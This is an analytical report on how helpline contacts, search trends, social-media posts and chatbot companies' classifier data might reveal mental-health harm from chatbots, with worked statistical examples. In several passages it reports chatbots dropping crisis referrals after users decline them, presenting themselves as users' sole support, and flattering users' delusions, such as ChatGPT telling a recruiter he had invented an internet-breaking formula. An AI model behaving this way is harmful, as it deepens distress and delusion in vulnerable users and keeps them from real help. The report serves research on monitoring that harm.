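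In October 2026, the helpline spunout reported that chatbots were referring more young people to its text line and that these young people were arriving in greater distress (Casey, 2026, *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*). Counsellors needed longer to calm them, and called the emergency services when they couldn't. Spunout's May report had already described a consistent rise in chatbot referrals, both in its own data and at affiliated services in Britain, the United States and Canada.

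That report also shows that serious cases grew faster than the service as a whole. Over the previous year, conversations with someone at imminent risk rose by 29%, emergency interventions by 30% and safeguarding reports by 39%. In the first quarter of 2026, emergency interventions were 72% higher than in 2025.

These figures cover everyone who used the service, so they can't show whether chatbot referrals caused the increase, and spunout doesn't say how many people chatbots referred. Its chart of how people heard about the service has categories such as Google, social media and friends, but none for chatbots. The chart is based on about 27,000 answers from 250,000 conversations.

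Even if people referred by chatbots arrive in greater distress, the chatbot may not have caused it. Chatbots tend to give out helpline numbers when a user says something alarming, so the people they refer should be more distressed, on average, than people who find the service through an Instagram post. But the chatbot may also have made them worse, or kept them talking for weeks when they needed help sooner.

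The trend also varies from place to place. Kids Helpline in Australia contacted police or child protection 5,190 times in 2025, 350% more than in 2018, according to The Daily Aus' *Kids Helpline contacts authorities 5,190 times in 2025* (2026). The charity attributes the rise to young people putting off asking for help because of stigma and fear of judgement. Boys Town, which runs an American hotline, found that contacts from people in the middle of a suicide attempt fell in five of the seven months it analysed.

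### How often chatbots refer people

Recent tests of whether chatbots direct users to outside help have had very different results. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. Each opened with a statement about suicide, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, nearly always with a specific resource such as a crisis line.

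The simulated user then refused each recommendation to seek help, up to ten times, until the chatbot stopped making them. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five available comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. The chatbots that stopped soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.

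The AI company Scale AI found a much lower referral rate. In its DistressBench test, chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the user's distress but failed to offer resources such as a hotline in 35% of conversations, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026). *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports the same pattern. The failures were most common in longer conversations, which may explain much of the difference, since the simulated users in the study by Nepal and colleagues mentioned suicide straight away. That study also tested the models without the extra instructions that companies add to their apps. Whether people type or speak can also matter. In an earlier test, ChatGPT gave a CrisisTalk journalist crisis resources in a text chat but not in a voice conversation.

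For a helpline, the number of chatbot referrals depends on three things:

referrals = people who disclose distress × share the chatbot refers × share who then make contact

Suppose 10,000 people a week tell a chatbot they are suicidal, the chatbot refers 65% of them to a helpline, and 5% of those referred contact it. The helpline gets 325 contacts. If an update raises the referral rate to 99.7%, the helpline gets 499. If a one-click button then raises the share who make contact to 7.5%, the helpline gets 748. Contacts have more than doubled, although no more people are in distress. The 5% and 7.5% are invented, but Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see crisis-line information while searching online about suicide go on to call.

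If a chatbot update refers more people to helplines, an analyst who doesn't know about the update could easily mistake the rise in calls for an increase in harm. If the extra calls also prevented some emergencies, calls would rise while hospital visits fell. Analysts therefore need companies' release dates to interpret helpline data, and it would help if companies also published how often their chatbots refer people to helplines.

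### People who confide in a chatbot instead

Other people talk to a chatbot and never call a helpline. According to NPR, Sophie Rottenberg told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. If harm mostly affects people like her, helpline calls will not rise before it happens, and may fall.

It is not clear how common this is. In Mind's survey, 60% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health said they had done so instead of using formal support, such as a GP or talking therapy. A researcher interviewed by CrisisTalk about a study of young Americans said a third used AI as a substitute for care. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey of adolescents in England, which suggests that chatbots add to other kinds of help rather than replacing them. None of these findings is specifically about helplines, and someone who avoids a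 GP might still text a crisis line.

Nobody can reliably turn Childline's count into a rate per user, because estimates of how many adolescents have turned to chatbots for mental-health support vary widely. The survey Sandle describes found that nearly 3% had done so, while Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* puts the figure for England and Wales at about eight times that. The surveys probably asked about different things.

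Fewer calls may also mean that chatbots are helping people avoid crises. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 20% of people who had used chatbots said this had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But Samaritans worries that people who form a bond with a chatbot will put off talking to a real person. If they do, calls might fall at first and then rise months later, when the callers are in a worse state.

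Substitution also complicates the statistical tests. A Granger test can detect that falling calls predict rising harm, because the coefficients on past calls can be negative, but a warning system that looks only for rises in calls would miss this. If chatbots send some people to helplines and keep others away, the two effects could cancel out in the total number of calls.

### What helplines could ask

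Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* states that the company sends helplines nothing about a user's conversations or account. This protects users, but it also means that a helpline usually has to ask whether a chatbot was involved. A few short questions would separate harm, referral and mere mention:

| Question | What the answer shows |
|---|---|
| How did you find us today? (with "an AI chatbot" as an option) | Whether this is a chatbot referral |
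| Have you talked to an AI chatbot about this problem? | Whether the person uses one, even if they wouldn't have mentioned it |
| Did it make things better, worse or neither? | Possible harm |
| When did things start to get worse? | A rough date for the harm |
| Are you contacting us about yourself or someone else? | Whether a relative or friend has noticed the problem |

Helplines should record the answers separately, because one contact can involve both a referral and harm. A chatbot might encourage someone's delusions for months and then give them a crisis number when they mention suicide. The 12-year-old who contacted Childline would count as a user and, as far as Martin's account shows, not as a referral. Only her answer to the third question would give some idea of whether the chatbot had harmed her, and that answer would be her own judgement rather than proof.

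The most useful figure would probably be the share of chatbot users contacting the helpline who say the chatbot made things worse. Unlike the number of tagged contacts, this share would not rise just because more people used chatbots. It could still fall if chatbots began referring many people they had not harmed, so the helpline should also calculate it without people referred by chatbots.

Counsellors can't ask five questions of someone who is about to attempt suicide, and an optional survey afterwards would miss many of the worst cases. Only about 13% of Crisis Text Line's conversations lead to a completed survey. It might be better to ask the questions in a random sample of conversations, once the person is safe, and let the counsellor fill in what is already clear.

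People reach spunout's service by texting HELLO to its number. If chatbots told users to text a different word, the service could count chatbot referrals every day without asking people how they found it. The count would include people too distressed to answer questions.

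## Search queries

Some people who would never contact a helpline type the same worry into a search engine. Search data also arrive quickly, and in the study by Mellor and colleagues they gave some of the longest lead times over COVID-19 hospital admissions. Harm from chatbots is harder to track this way because it is much rarer than COVID-19. The searches that would best indicate it are too few to measure, and more common searches mostly rise and fall with news coverage.

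### What Google Trends returns

Researchers usually get search data from Google Trends, a free tool that shows how popular a search term is but not how many searches it received. Google explains that the tool takes a sample of all searches, divides the number for the term by the total for the same place and period, and rescales the result from 0 to 100. The highest point on a chart becomes 100 and every other point is a percentage of it, according to Google News Initiative's *Google Trends understanding the data*.

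One week of unusually heavy searching can flatten the rest of a search-volume chart. In a hypothetical example, searches for a phrase such as "chatbot delusions" rise by 40% between January and June, then a news story makes the phrase famous in August. The August spike could make the earlier rise hard to see.

| Week | Searches per billion | Score in a chart made in July | Score in a chart made in September |
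|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week in January | 20 | 71 | 1 |
| Ordinary week in June | 28 | 100 | 1 |
| Week of the news story in August | 2,000 | – | 100 |

The July chart shows the rise, but January and June look the same in the September chart because the tool rounds scores to whole numbers. An analyst can still see the rise by requesting a period that ends before August, but can't combine the two charts' scores into one series without rescaling them.

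Scores for rare terms are even less reliable. If very few people search for a term, its score is 0. Google adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that an isolated spike in a rare term may not reflect any real searches. A Granger test on such a series would have little usable data, and the noise would make a real link look weaker than it is. Google also drops repeated searches by the same person over a short period, so someone who searches for the same thing 20 times in one night may count only once.

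Searches by people whom chatbots have harmed probably fall below the threshold. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that researchers classified 28 of 215,712 mental-health patients in one American health system (0.013%) as cases of AI psychosis, based on their records. Doctors may have missed others, but even a much larger number would be hard to detect in search data. People make about 8.5 billion Google searches a day, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health* (Loch and Kotov, 2025). If 1,000 people with AI-associated delusions each made ten relevant searches in the same week, those would be about one in six million of that week's searches, spread over many wordings.

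### Who is searching, and why

People's searches may show signs of mental illness well before they are first admitted to hospital. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* describes a study of 20 people who shared their Google histories from before their first hospital stay for psychosis. Three quarters had looked for information about mental health, and the same proportion had typed their delusions into the search box. Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues (2020) analysed 405,523 searches by 105 people in *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity*. Loch and Kotov note that a year before the patients' first psychiatric admission, their searches already differed from those of healthy volunteers.

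These researchers had each person's full history and knew who was later hospitalized. Google Trends provides neither, so it can't show whether a search for "is ChatGPT conscious" came from someone losing touch with reality or from a student writing an essay, and there are probably far more such students.

A relative's search can be much more specific. Someone who searches for "husband thinks ChatGPT is alive" has named both the problem and the product, perhaps weeks before a hospital admission. But almost nobody will use exactly those words, so the score will be 0. Relatives also can't search this way unless they know about the chatbot, and the parents of Sophie Rottenberg and Juliana Peralta learned of its role only months after their daughters died.

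Terms such as "AI psychosis" are searched often enough to measure because the press made them popular. Most people who search for one have probably read an article about it. Some will be worried relatives who have just learned a name for what they are seeing and would otherwise have searched for something like "sudden paranoia". Searches for the new term can then rise because people have changed their wording, even if no more families are affected.

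Scams prompt another kind of search, a check on whether a message or website is genuine, which may come before any money is lost.

### A lead made of publicity

A lawsuit over an old death can make searches seem to predict entries in a news-built incident database. In this invented example, a family sues in week 2:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search score | 5 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
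| New database entries | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The cross-correlation between searches and articles is 0.57 with no time shift and 0.80 when searches lead by a week, but this makes searches an early sign of more articles rather than of harm.

Publicity can also increase the number of reports that people send directly to an authority. In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026) studied reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. In July 2023, European regulators began a widely noticed review of the psychiatric safety of such drugs. Panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42.0 per 10,000 in 2023–2024.

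Some of that increase could reflect a change in who was taking the drug, since more people had begun to use it to lose weight. Melamed and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, sex and the reason for taking it, and compared semaglutide with a similar diabetes drug, dulaglutide. Over the whole period, the odds that a report mentioned a panic attack were 2.8 times as high for semaglutide as for dulaglutide. Before July 2023 they were only 1.4 times as high, and chance could explain that difference. Clinical trials showed no consistent increase in panic attacks. Searches for "Ozempic anxiety" could therefore have correlated strongly with these reports even if the drug caused no additional panic attacks.

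One precaution is to add a third series, the number of news articles about chatbot harm, to both regressions in the Granger test. Searches then pass the test only if they improve the prediction beyond what past articles and past database entries provide. This is only a partial solution, because a viral post can raise searches before any newspaper covers the story, and an article count gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a short item on page 20.

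### The failure of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was the best-known attempt to track illness through searches. Google launched it in 2008, after comparing 50 million common search terms with official figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness and choosing 45 that matched well. Its estimates closely matched the official figures for past winters, and they were about a day old, while the official figures took one to two weeks.

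Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model, but in early 2013 its estimate of doctor visits was more than twice the official one. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found in their 2014 article *The Parable of Google Flu* that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from official figures a couple of weeks old would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

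With 50 million candidate terms and only a few winters of data, some terms will match flu only because both peak in winter, as searches about high-school basketball did. Search behaviour also changed. *Early identification of adverse drug reactions from search log data* (White, Wang and colleagues, 2016) mentions news coverage and changes to search engines among the factors that can distort such data. If a search engine starts to suggest flu remedies to people who type "cough", searches for flu remedies will rise even if flu cases don't.

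People noticed the failure because official flu figures came out every week. Nobody publishes a comparable count for chatbot harm, so a search index for it could be wrong by a factor of two for years before anyone found out.

### Suicide searches and suicide rates

On 31 March 2017, Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama series about a teenage girl's suicide. Suicide-related searches rose by 19% over the next three weeks, according to a study cited in *Suicide portrayal in the Canadian media*. Searches for both suicide methods and hotline numbers rose, so the total doesn't show whether more people were in danger or more were looking for help.

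Researchers still disagree about whether suicides rose too. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues reported in 2019 that they rose among American boys aged 10 to 17. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the long-term trend and the autocorrelation from the same monthly figures and again found an increase for boys in April, but found an equally large one in March, before the release. Suicide among young men aged 15 to 19 had risen by 20% between 2016 and 2017, which Romer thought was too much to blame on one television series. An effect in boys was also odd because the main character was a girl. For girls, Romer found a smaller rise in April that could have been chance.

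Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that their models had allowed for both trend and season, while Romer's ignored season. Netflix had also been showing trailers to young people throughout March. Boys account for most suicides at that age, and the series includes a boy's suicide attempt. A separate study that included people up to 19 had found an increase in both sexes. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, answered that an effect should follow the release, and that trailers were unlikely to do as much harm as the series.

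The argument depends heavily on two months of data. Monthly suicide counts in this age group vary a lot, so failing to find a difference between March and April is weak evidence that there was none. Romer points out that weekly figures might help by showing whether the March rise had ended before the release. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles about the series, describes both harms and benefits but finds the studies too limited to establish a cause.

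If the series did cause deaths, the same publicity caused both the harm and the rise in searches. Coverage of a chatbot-related suicide could likewise increase searches, and possibly self-harm, without any change in how the chatbot behaves.

Studies that cover longer periods disagree about whether searches can predict suicide rates. In *Estimating suicide occurrence statistics using Google Trends* (2016), Kristoufek, Moat and Preis found that adding search data to earlier suicide figures improved estimates of the number of suicides in England. Such estimates could be useful because official counts take a long time to appear. In *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates* (2017), Tran, Andel and colleagues systematically collected search terms for the United States, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and controlled for trends and other sources of false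 correlation. Some terms predicted suicide rates, but they differed by country, and the number of significant results was about what chance would produce.

Loch and Kotov's review includes many studies that found correlations. Some of the search terms make sense, such as "anxiety disorder" and "laid off", but one was "allergy". Suicides and hay fever both tend to peak in spring in many countries, which may fully explain that correlation. Loch and Kotov conclude that the evidence linking search trends to a population's mental health is inconclusive. Because researchers can choose from dozens of terms and many possible time shifts, some correlations could arise by chance, so the negative result from Tran and colleagues deserves more weight than a list of terms that correlated.

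### Drug side effects in search logs

Drug safety is the closest precedent, because drugs, like chatbots, have many users and harm some of them. In the United States, patients, doctors and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the FDA, which may later add a warning to the drug's label. White and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested whether searches on Bing could reveal a side effect before it was publicly known.

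The researchers started with 62 side effects that the FDA had added to drug labels in 2013, and a set of drugs paired with side effects they were not known to cause. For each pair, they used the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages, to find the first page that mentioned both the drug and the side effect. They counted only searches made before that date. This excluded people who searched because they had read about the problem, and it is a stronger precaution than adding a count of news articles.

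It also removed most of the cases. For about two thirds of the 62, a web page had mentioned the connection before the FDA acted, on average more than four years earlier. Only 15 real side effects and 59 false ones remained.

The researchers used search logs covering 57 million users from 2011 to 2013. For each pair of a drug and a possible side effect, they counted the users who searched for the drug and later for the side effect, and compared this count with the number expected if the two searches were unrelated. They measured success by the chance that a real side effect would score higher than a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

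| Data end this long before the side effect became public | All available pairs | Same 63 pairs throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 6 months | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 12 months | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 18 months | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 24 months | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A score of 0.82 is about as good as the score from the FDA's own reports on the same pairs a year or more before the label changes. But the figures are rough because they rest on 15 real side effects. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.68 to 0.95 for the first result and 0.46 to 0.81 for the result a year ahead. The second range includes the score expected from guessing. The lead is also over reporting, since most of the users whose searches made up the signal were presumably already having the side effect.

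False alarms are the main practical difficulty. At one threshold, the method caught 13 of the 15 real side effects but also flagged about 18 of the 59 false ones. A regulator watching thousands of drugs would start with a far higher proportion of false pairs of drugs and side effects, so it would get far more false alarms for each real one. *Validation of New Signal Detection Methods for Web Query Log Data* (Colilla, Yom Tov and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar problem with search-log methods, which found 80% of the signals in FDA reports but also many that weren't in those reports.

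The timing of searches matters for detecting harm from chatbots. When White and colleagues counted only people who typed the drug and the side effect into the same query, the score was 0.51, about the same as guessing. When they allowed two weeks between the searches, it was 0.84. People who put both in one query may be curious about a connection, while someone who searches for a drug and then, ten days later, for a rash probably has the rash. Detection therefore depends on linking one person's searches over time. Search companies can do that, but Google Trends can't, because it counts each query separately.

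Shang, Chen and Livoti (2017), in *Adverse drug reaction early warning using user search data*, found in Google Trends data that searches about side effects of Avandia, a diabetes drug, rose before the standard analysis of FDA reports gave a signal. The method also worked for two of three other drugs. But Avandia's possible effect on the heart was major news in 2007, so many of those searches may have come from people who had read about it.

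A search company could in principle adapt the Bing method by looking for people who search for a chatbot and, weeks later, for paranoia or a crisis line. This would work less well than it does for drugs, because a drug's name identifies a fairly small group of patients, while a large part of the population now searches for ChatGPT. However, *Postmarket Drug Surveillance Without Trial Costs* (Yom-Tov and Gabrilovich, 2013) found that Yahoo searches were better than official reports at revealing side effects that were milder and slower to appear. Harm from months of conversation resembles these side effects more than it resembles a sudden allergic reaction.

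### Drug side effects on social media

In *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?*, Duh, Cremieux and colleagues (2016) used a Granger test to check whether monthly online posts about two drugs helped to predict monthly formal reports to the FDA. The posts came from AskaPatient.com, a site where patients review medicines.

| Drug | Posts | FDA reports | Did posts predict reports? |
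|---|---|---|---|
| Atorvastatin, for cholesterol | 998 | 69,003 | No (p = 0.72) |
| Sibutramine, for weight loss | 270 | 7,383 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

Sibutramine left the American market in 2010 because it caused heart attacks and strokes. Posts about heart problems predicted FDA reports of heart problems, with a lead that Duh and colleagues put at 11 months.

That result is much weaker than it looks. The model used 11 monthly lags, so the test shows that something in the previous 11 months of posts improved the prediction, not that the lead was 11 months long. The regression had 23 coefficients and only 35 months of data, and the chi-squared test assumes a much larger sample. Only 38 posts mentioned heart problems. The result for all sibutramine posts, with four lags and 55 months of data, is more believable, but it is for only one of the two drugs.

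The reviews were a poor guide to the drugs' danger. Patients gave sibutramine an average of 4.0 out of 5 and atorvastatin, which doctors generally consider safe, 2.1. Patients liked sibutramine because it helped them lose weight. A chatbot that agrees with everything its users believe might get good reviews for similar reasons.

Larger studies of social media had mostly negative results. In *Evaluation of Facebook and Twitter Monitoring to Detect Safety Signals*, Pierce, Bouri and colleagues (2017) searched 935,246 posts for ten problems that the FDA had identified between 2011 and 2014. Software flagged 98,252 posts as possible side effects, and the researchers narrowed these down to 13 for doctors to assess. The posts provided evidence for two of the ten problems, and for one of them the first post came before the first FDA report.

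WEB-RADR, a European drug-safety project, ran a much broader test. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, collected more than six million Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from March 2012 to March 2015. They checked the posts against 200 confirmed safety problems and the 62 label changes that White and colleagues had started from. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing, social media scored between 0.47 and 0.53, while VigiBase, an international database of formal reports, scored between 0.55 and 0.69.

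| | Social media | Formal reports |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed problems detected early (of 200) | 31 | 66 |
| Label changes detected early (of 62) | 4 | 17 |

Caster and colleagues concluded that this kind of monitoring performs poorly and shouldn't replace other drug-safety work. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, objects that WEB-RADR mostly recognised side effects by matching strings of text, a very basic method even then. The criticism is fair, because a modern language model would be far better than a word list at recognising the side effect in "my legs are killing me since the new pills". But no model can detect side effects that nobody posts about, and formal reports also missed most of the problems.

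Formal reports of harm from chatbots are so slow and incomplete that social media might provide earlier warnings more easily than it did for drugs. The drug studies suggest looking for a specific harm from a specific product and having people read the flagged posts, rather than waiting for a general rise in complaints about AI.

### People who ask a chatbot instead

People increasingly take their questions to chatbots, which is a newer problem for search data. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in a US court that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the month before for the first time, and attributed this to AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both could be true if people search more often outside Safari. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that requests for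 information grew from 14% to 24% of messages in about a year, and described this kind of use as a close substitute for web search.

The change probably affects questions about mental health too. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users had turned to chatbots for their mental health. Google's own AI features further complicate the counts, because Google Trends leaves out the searches that AI Mode and AI Overviews run to answer a question.

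A general move away from search wouldn't necessarily change a Google Trends score, because the score is based on a share of all searches. Suppose 100 in every million searches are about a mental-health crisis. If people take a fifth of their questions on every topic to chatbots, crisis searches still make up 100 in every million. But if they take 40% of their crisis questions and only 10% of the rest, the figure falls to about 67. Crisis searches would appear to have dropped by a third even if people were just as distressed as before.

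As with helpline calls, a fall in searches could seem to predict a rise in harm, in this case only because chatbot use was growing. Differencing would remove a steady decline, but not a sudden drop after a popular chatbot comes out.

Analysts could compare crisis searches with searches for an unrelated health problem, such as migraine. If both fall together, the likely cause is people asking chatbots instead of search engines. The comparison works only if people take both kinds of question to chatbots at the same rate, but they may prefer to ask a chatbot about embarrassing topics. It is least reliable for the people most at risk, because someone who already confides in ChatGPT for hours a day will probably ask it about paranoia too.

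## Signals from the chatbot apps themselves

A chatbot company's software can detect talk of suicide within seconds, long before anyone calls a helpline or a journalist hears about it. The NHS COVID-19 and ZOE apps gave researchers weekly or irregular data, but a company such as OpenAI could count warning signs every day. OpenAI seems to have published such figures only once, and outsiders would find even daily figures hard to interpret.

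### What the company can see

| Company record | When the company has it | What else can raise the count |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations its software flags | Within seconds | New detection software, more fiction about suicide |
| Long sessions | The same day | New features, exam season |
| Crisis messages shown to users | Within seconds | A lower threshold for showing them |
| Emails and complaints | When someone reads them | News coverage |

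Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to scan conversations with its chatbot Claude as they happen. If the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner appears with links to helplines. According to Anthropic's protocol, the banner also appears for fiction about suicide and for people who want to help someone else, so a daily count of banners would include these conversations too.

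Human review takes longer. OpenAI (2025) tells parents it may notify them if its software and trained reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. The number of cases confirmed by reviewers would stop rising once the team reached capacity, even if flags kept increasing.

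In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links the accounts, so many of the tests may have ended too soon. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. In either case, the number of alerts sent to parents would be a poor measure of the number of conversations flagged.

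Flags also don't help if nobody monitors the totals. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). But *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and weren't yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

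One of OpenAI's first warnings came by email in March 2025, about five months before the Raine lawsuit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of messages from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. A count of complaints would have missed these people because they were delighted with the product. People who ask chatbots for mental-health advice are mostly satisfied too. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, the study behind RAND's survey figures, found that 91.7% of young Americans who had asked for such advice called it somewhat or very helpful.

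Session length may be a better sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because lonely or distressed people talk to chatbots more. Average use would barely reflect a rise in very long sessions. According to 凤凰网's summary of OpenAI's first report on teenagers, they use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. If that share doubled from 1% to 2%, the average would rise by only about two minutes.

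### From conversations to a weekly rate

To calculate a weekly rate from conversations, a company first defines what to count, such as explicit signs of suicidal planning. It then runs a classifier over the week's conversations, or a random sample of them, and divides the number of users with at least one flagged conversation by the number of users active that week.

The share of users flagged depends partly on how much people chat. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000. Someone who sends 10 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 20 has about a 0.2% chance. If everyone sent twice as many messages, the share of users with a false flag would roughly double.

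OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave rates for three kinds of distress. The last column applies these rates to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
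| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users fall into more than one row. The suicide percentage for messages includes both explicit and implicit signs, while the one for users includes only explicit signs. OpenAI said all of these figures were initial estimates that might change materially.

No later estimate seems to have replaced them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new number of weekly users, 900 million, but no new rates. In August 2026, NPR multiplied the old 0.15% by the 900 million to get 1.35 million people a week. The increase from 1.2 million comes entirely from the growth in users and doesn't show whether the rate changed. There is still only one estimate of the rate, which is too few to run a cross-correlation.

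These figures measure distress in conversations, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Someone who was suicidal before opening the app counts toward the 0.15%, even if the conversation helped. The figures may also miss some people whom the chatbot harms. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Such a conversation needn't mention suicide, and it may look more like excitement about mathematics than psychosis.

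The share of bad replies would track harm more closely, because a faulty update should raise it even if the number of users in distress doesn't rise. OpenAI estimated that a recent update had made replies that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common in sensitive conversations, but it did not publish the share itself. Whether a reply meets those standards is also partly a matter of judgement, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

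### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 0.15% of users really do show signs of suicidal planning. A classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of them, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves 99% of everyone else alone. Out of a million users:

- 1,500 show signs of suicidal planning, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them
- 998,500 do not, and the classifier flags 9,985 of them by mistake

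The classifier flags 11,335 people, but only 1,350 of those flags (about 12%) are correct. OpenAI makes the same point about tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even when they are very accurate.

The raw share of users flagged would be 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI did not publish the sensitivity or specificity behind its 0.15% figure. If that figure is a raw share, the specificity must be at least 99.85%, because otherwise false flags alone would exceed it. The company may instead have corrected it for errors.

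This correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the specificity were really 98.9% and the company assumed 99%, its corrected estimate would be 0.26% instead of 0.15%. Checking for missed cases also takes a lot of work. In the example, the classifier misses 150 people among almost 989,000 without a flag, so reviewers would have to check about 6,600 people to find one.

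### Trends, and what breaks them

Even a classifier that is usually wrong can show a trend if its error rates stay the same. In the example, the share of users flagged is always

share flagged = 1% + 0.89 × true share

Adding a constant to a series, or multiplying it by one, changes neither a cross-correlation nor a Granger test. A rise in suicidal planning would therefore appear in the flags at the right time, although it would look much smaller than it was. A small change in the error rates can easily swamp it:

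| Per million users | Correct flags | False flags | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 | – |
| Suicidal planning doubles | 2,700 | 9,970 | 12,670 | +12% |
| Specificity falls to 98.8% | 1,350 | 11,982 | 13,332 | +18% |
| Suicidal planning doubles and specificity rises to 99.5% | 2,700 | 4,985 | 7,685 | −32% |

In the last row, the company has improved its classifier, and the series falls by a third even though the problem doubles. Classifier changes are routine. Anthropic says it regularly updates its detection systems, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

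The error rates can also change while the classifier stays the same, a problem known as classifier drift. Users adopt new slang, or learn to present a question about suicide as part of a story. They also start using the chatbot for different things, as *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's own figures. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of writing requests, because some are fiction, and 0.5% of all others. The fall in writing would cut false flags from about 1% of requests to 0.8%, which is more than enough to hide a rise in real cases from 0.15% to 0.3%.

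A new chatbot model can have a similar effect. If it asks users more questions about how they feel, more of them will mention suicidal thoughts, even if they are no more distressed than before.

The best way to handle a new classifier is to run it alongside the old one for several weeks, then apply it to stored conversations from earlier months. The company must keep those conversations to do this, which some users will dislike. These steps don't solve the problem of a new chatbot model, because nobody can know what users would have said to the old one. If the company releases the model to a random group of users first, it can compare them with everyone else.

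Figures on rule-breaking are at least as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and, in a later edition of the same page, 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more users, more abuse, mass creation of fake accounts or better detection.

### How the definition changes the result

In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the prevalence of these discussions depends on how they are defined. They used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The narrow definition included only conversations in which a real, identifiable person was explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, while the broad one included any conversation that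 touched on mental health.

| Definition | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,317 | 0.21% |
| Broad | 30,394 | 4.90% |

A company that switched from the narrow definition to the broad one would report a 23-fold rise on the same conversations.

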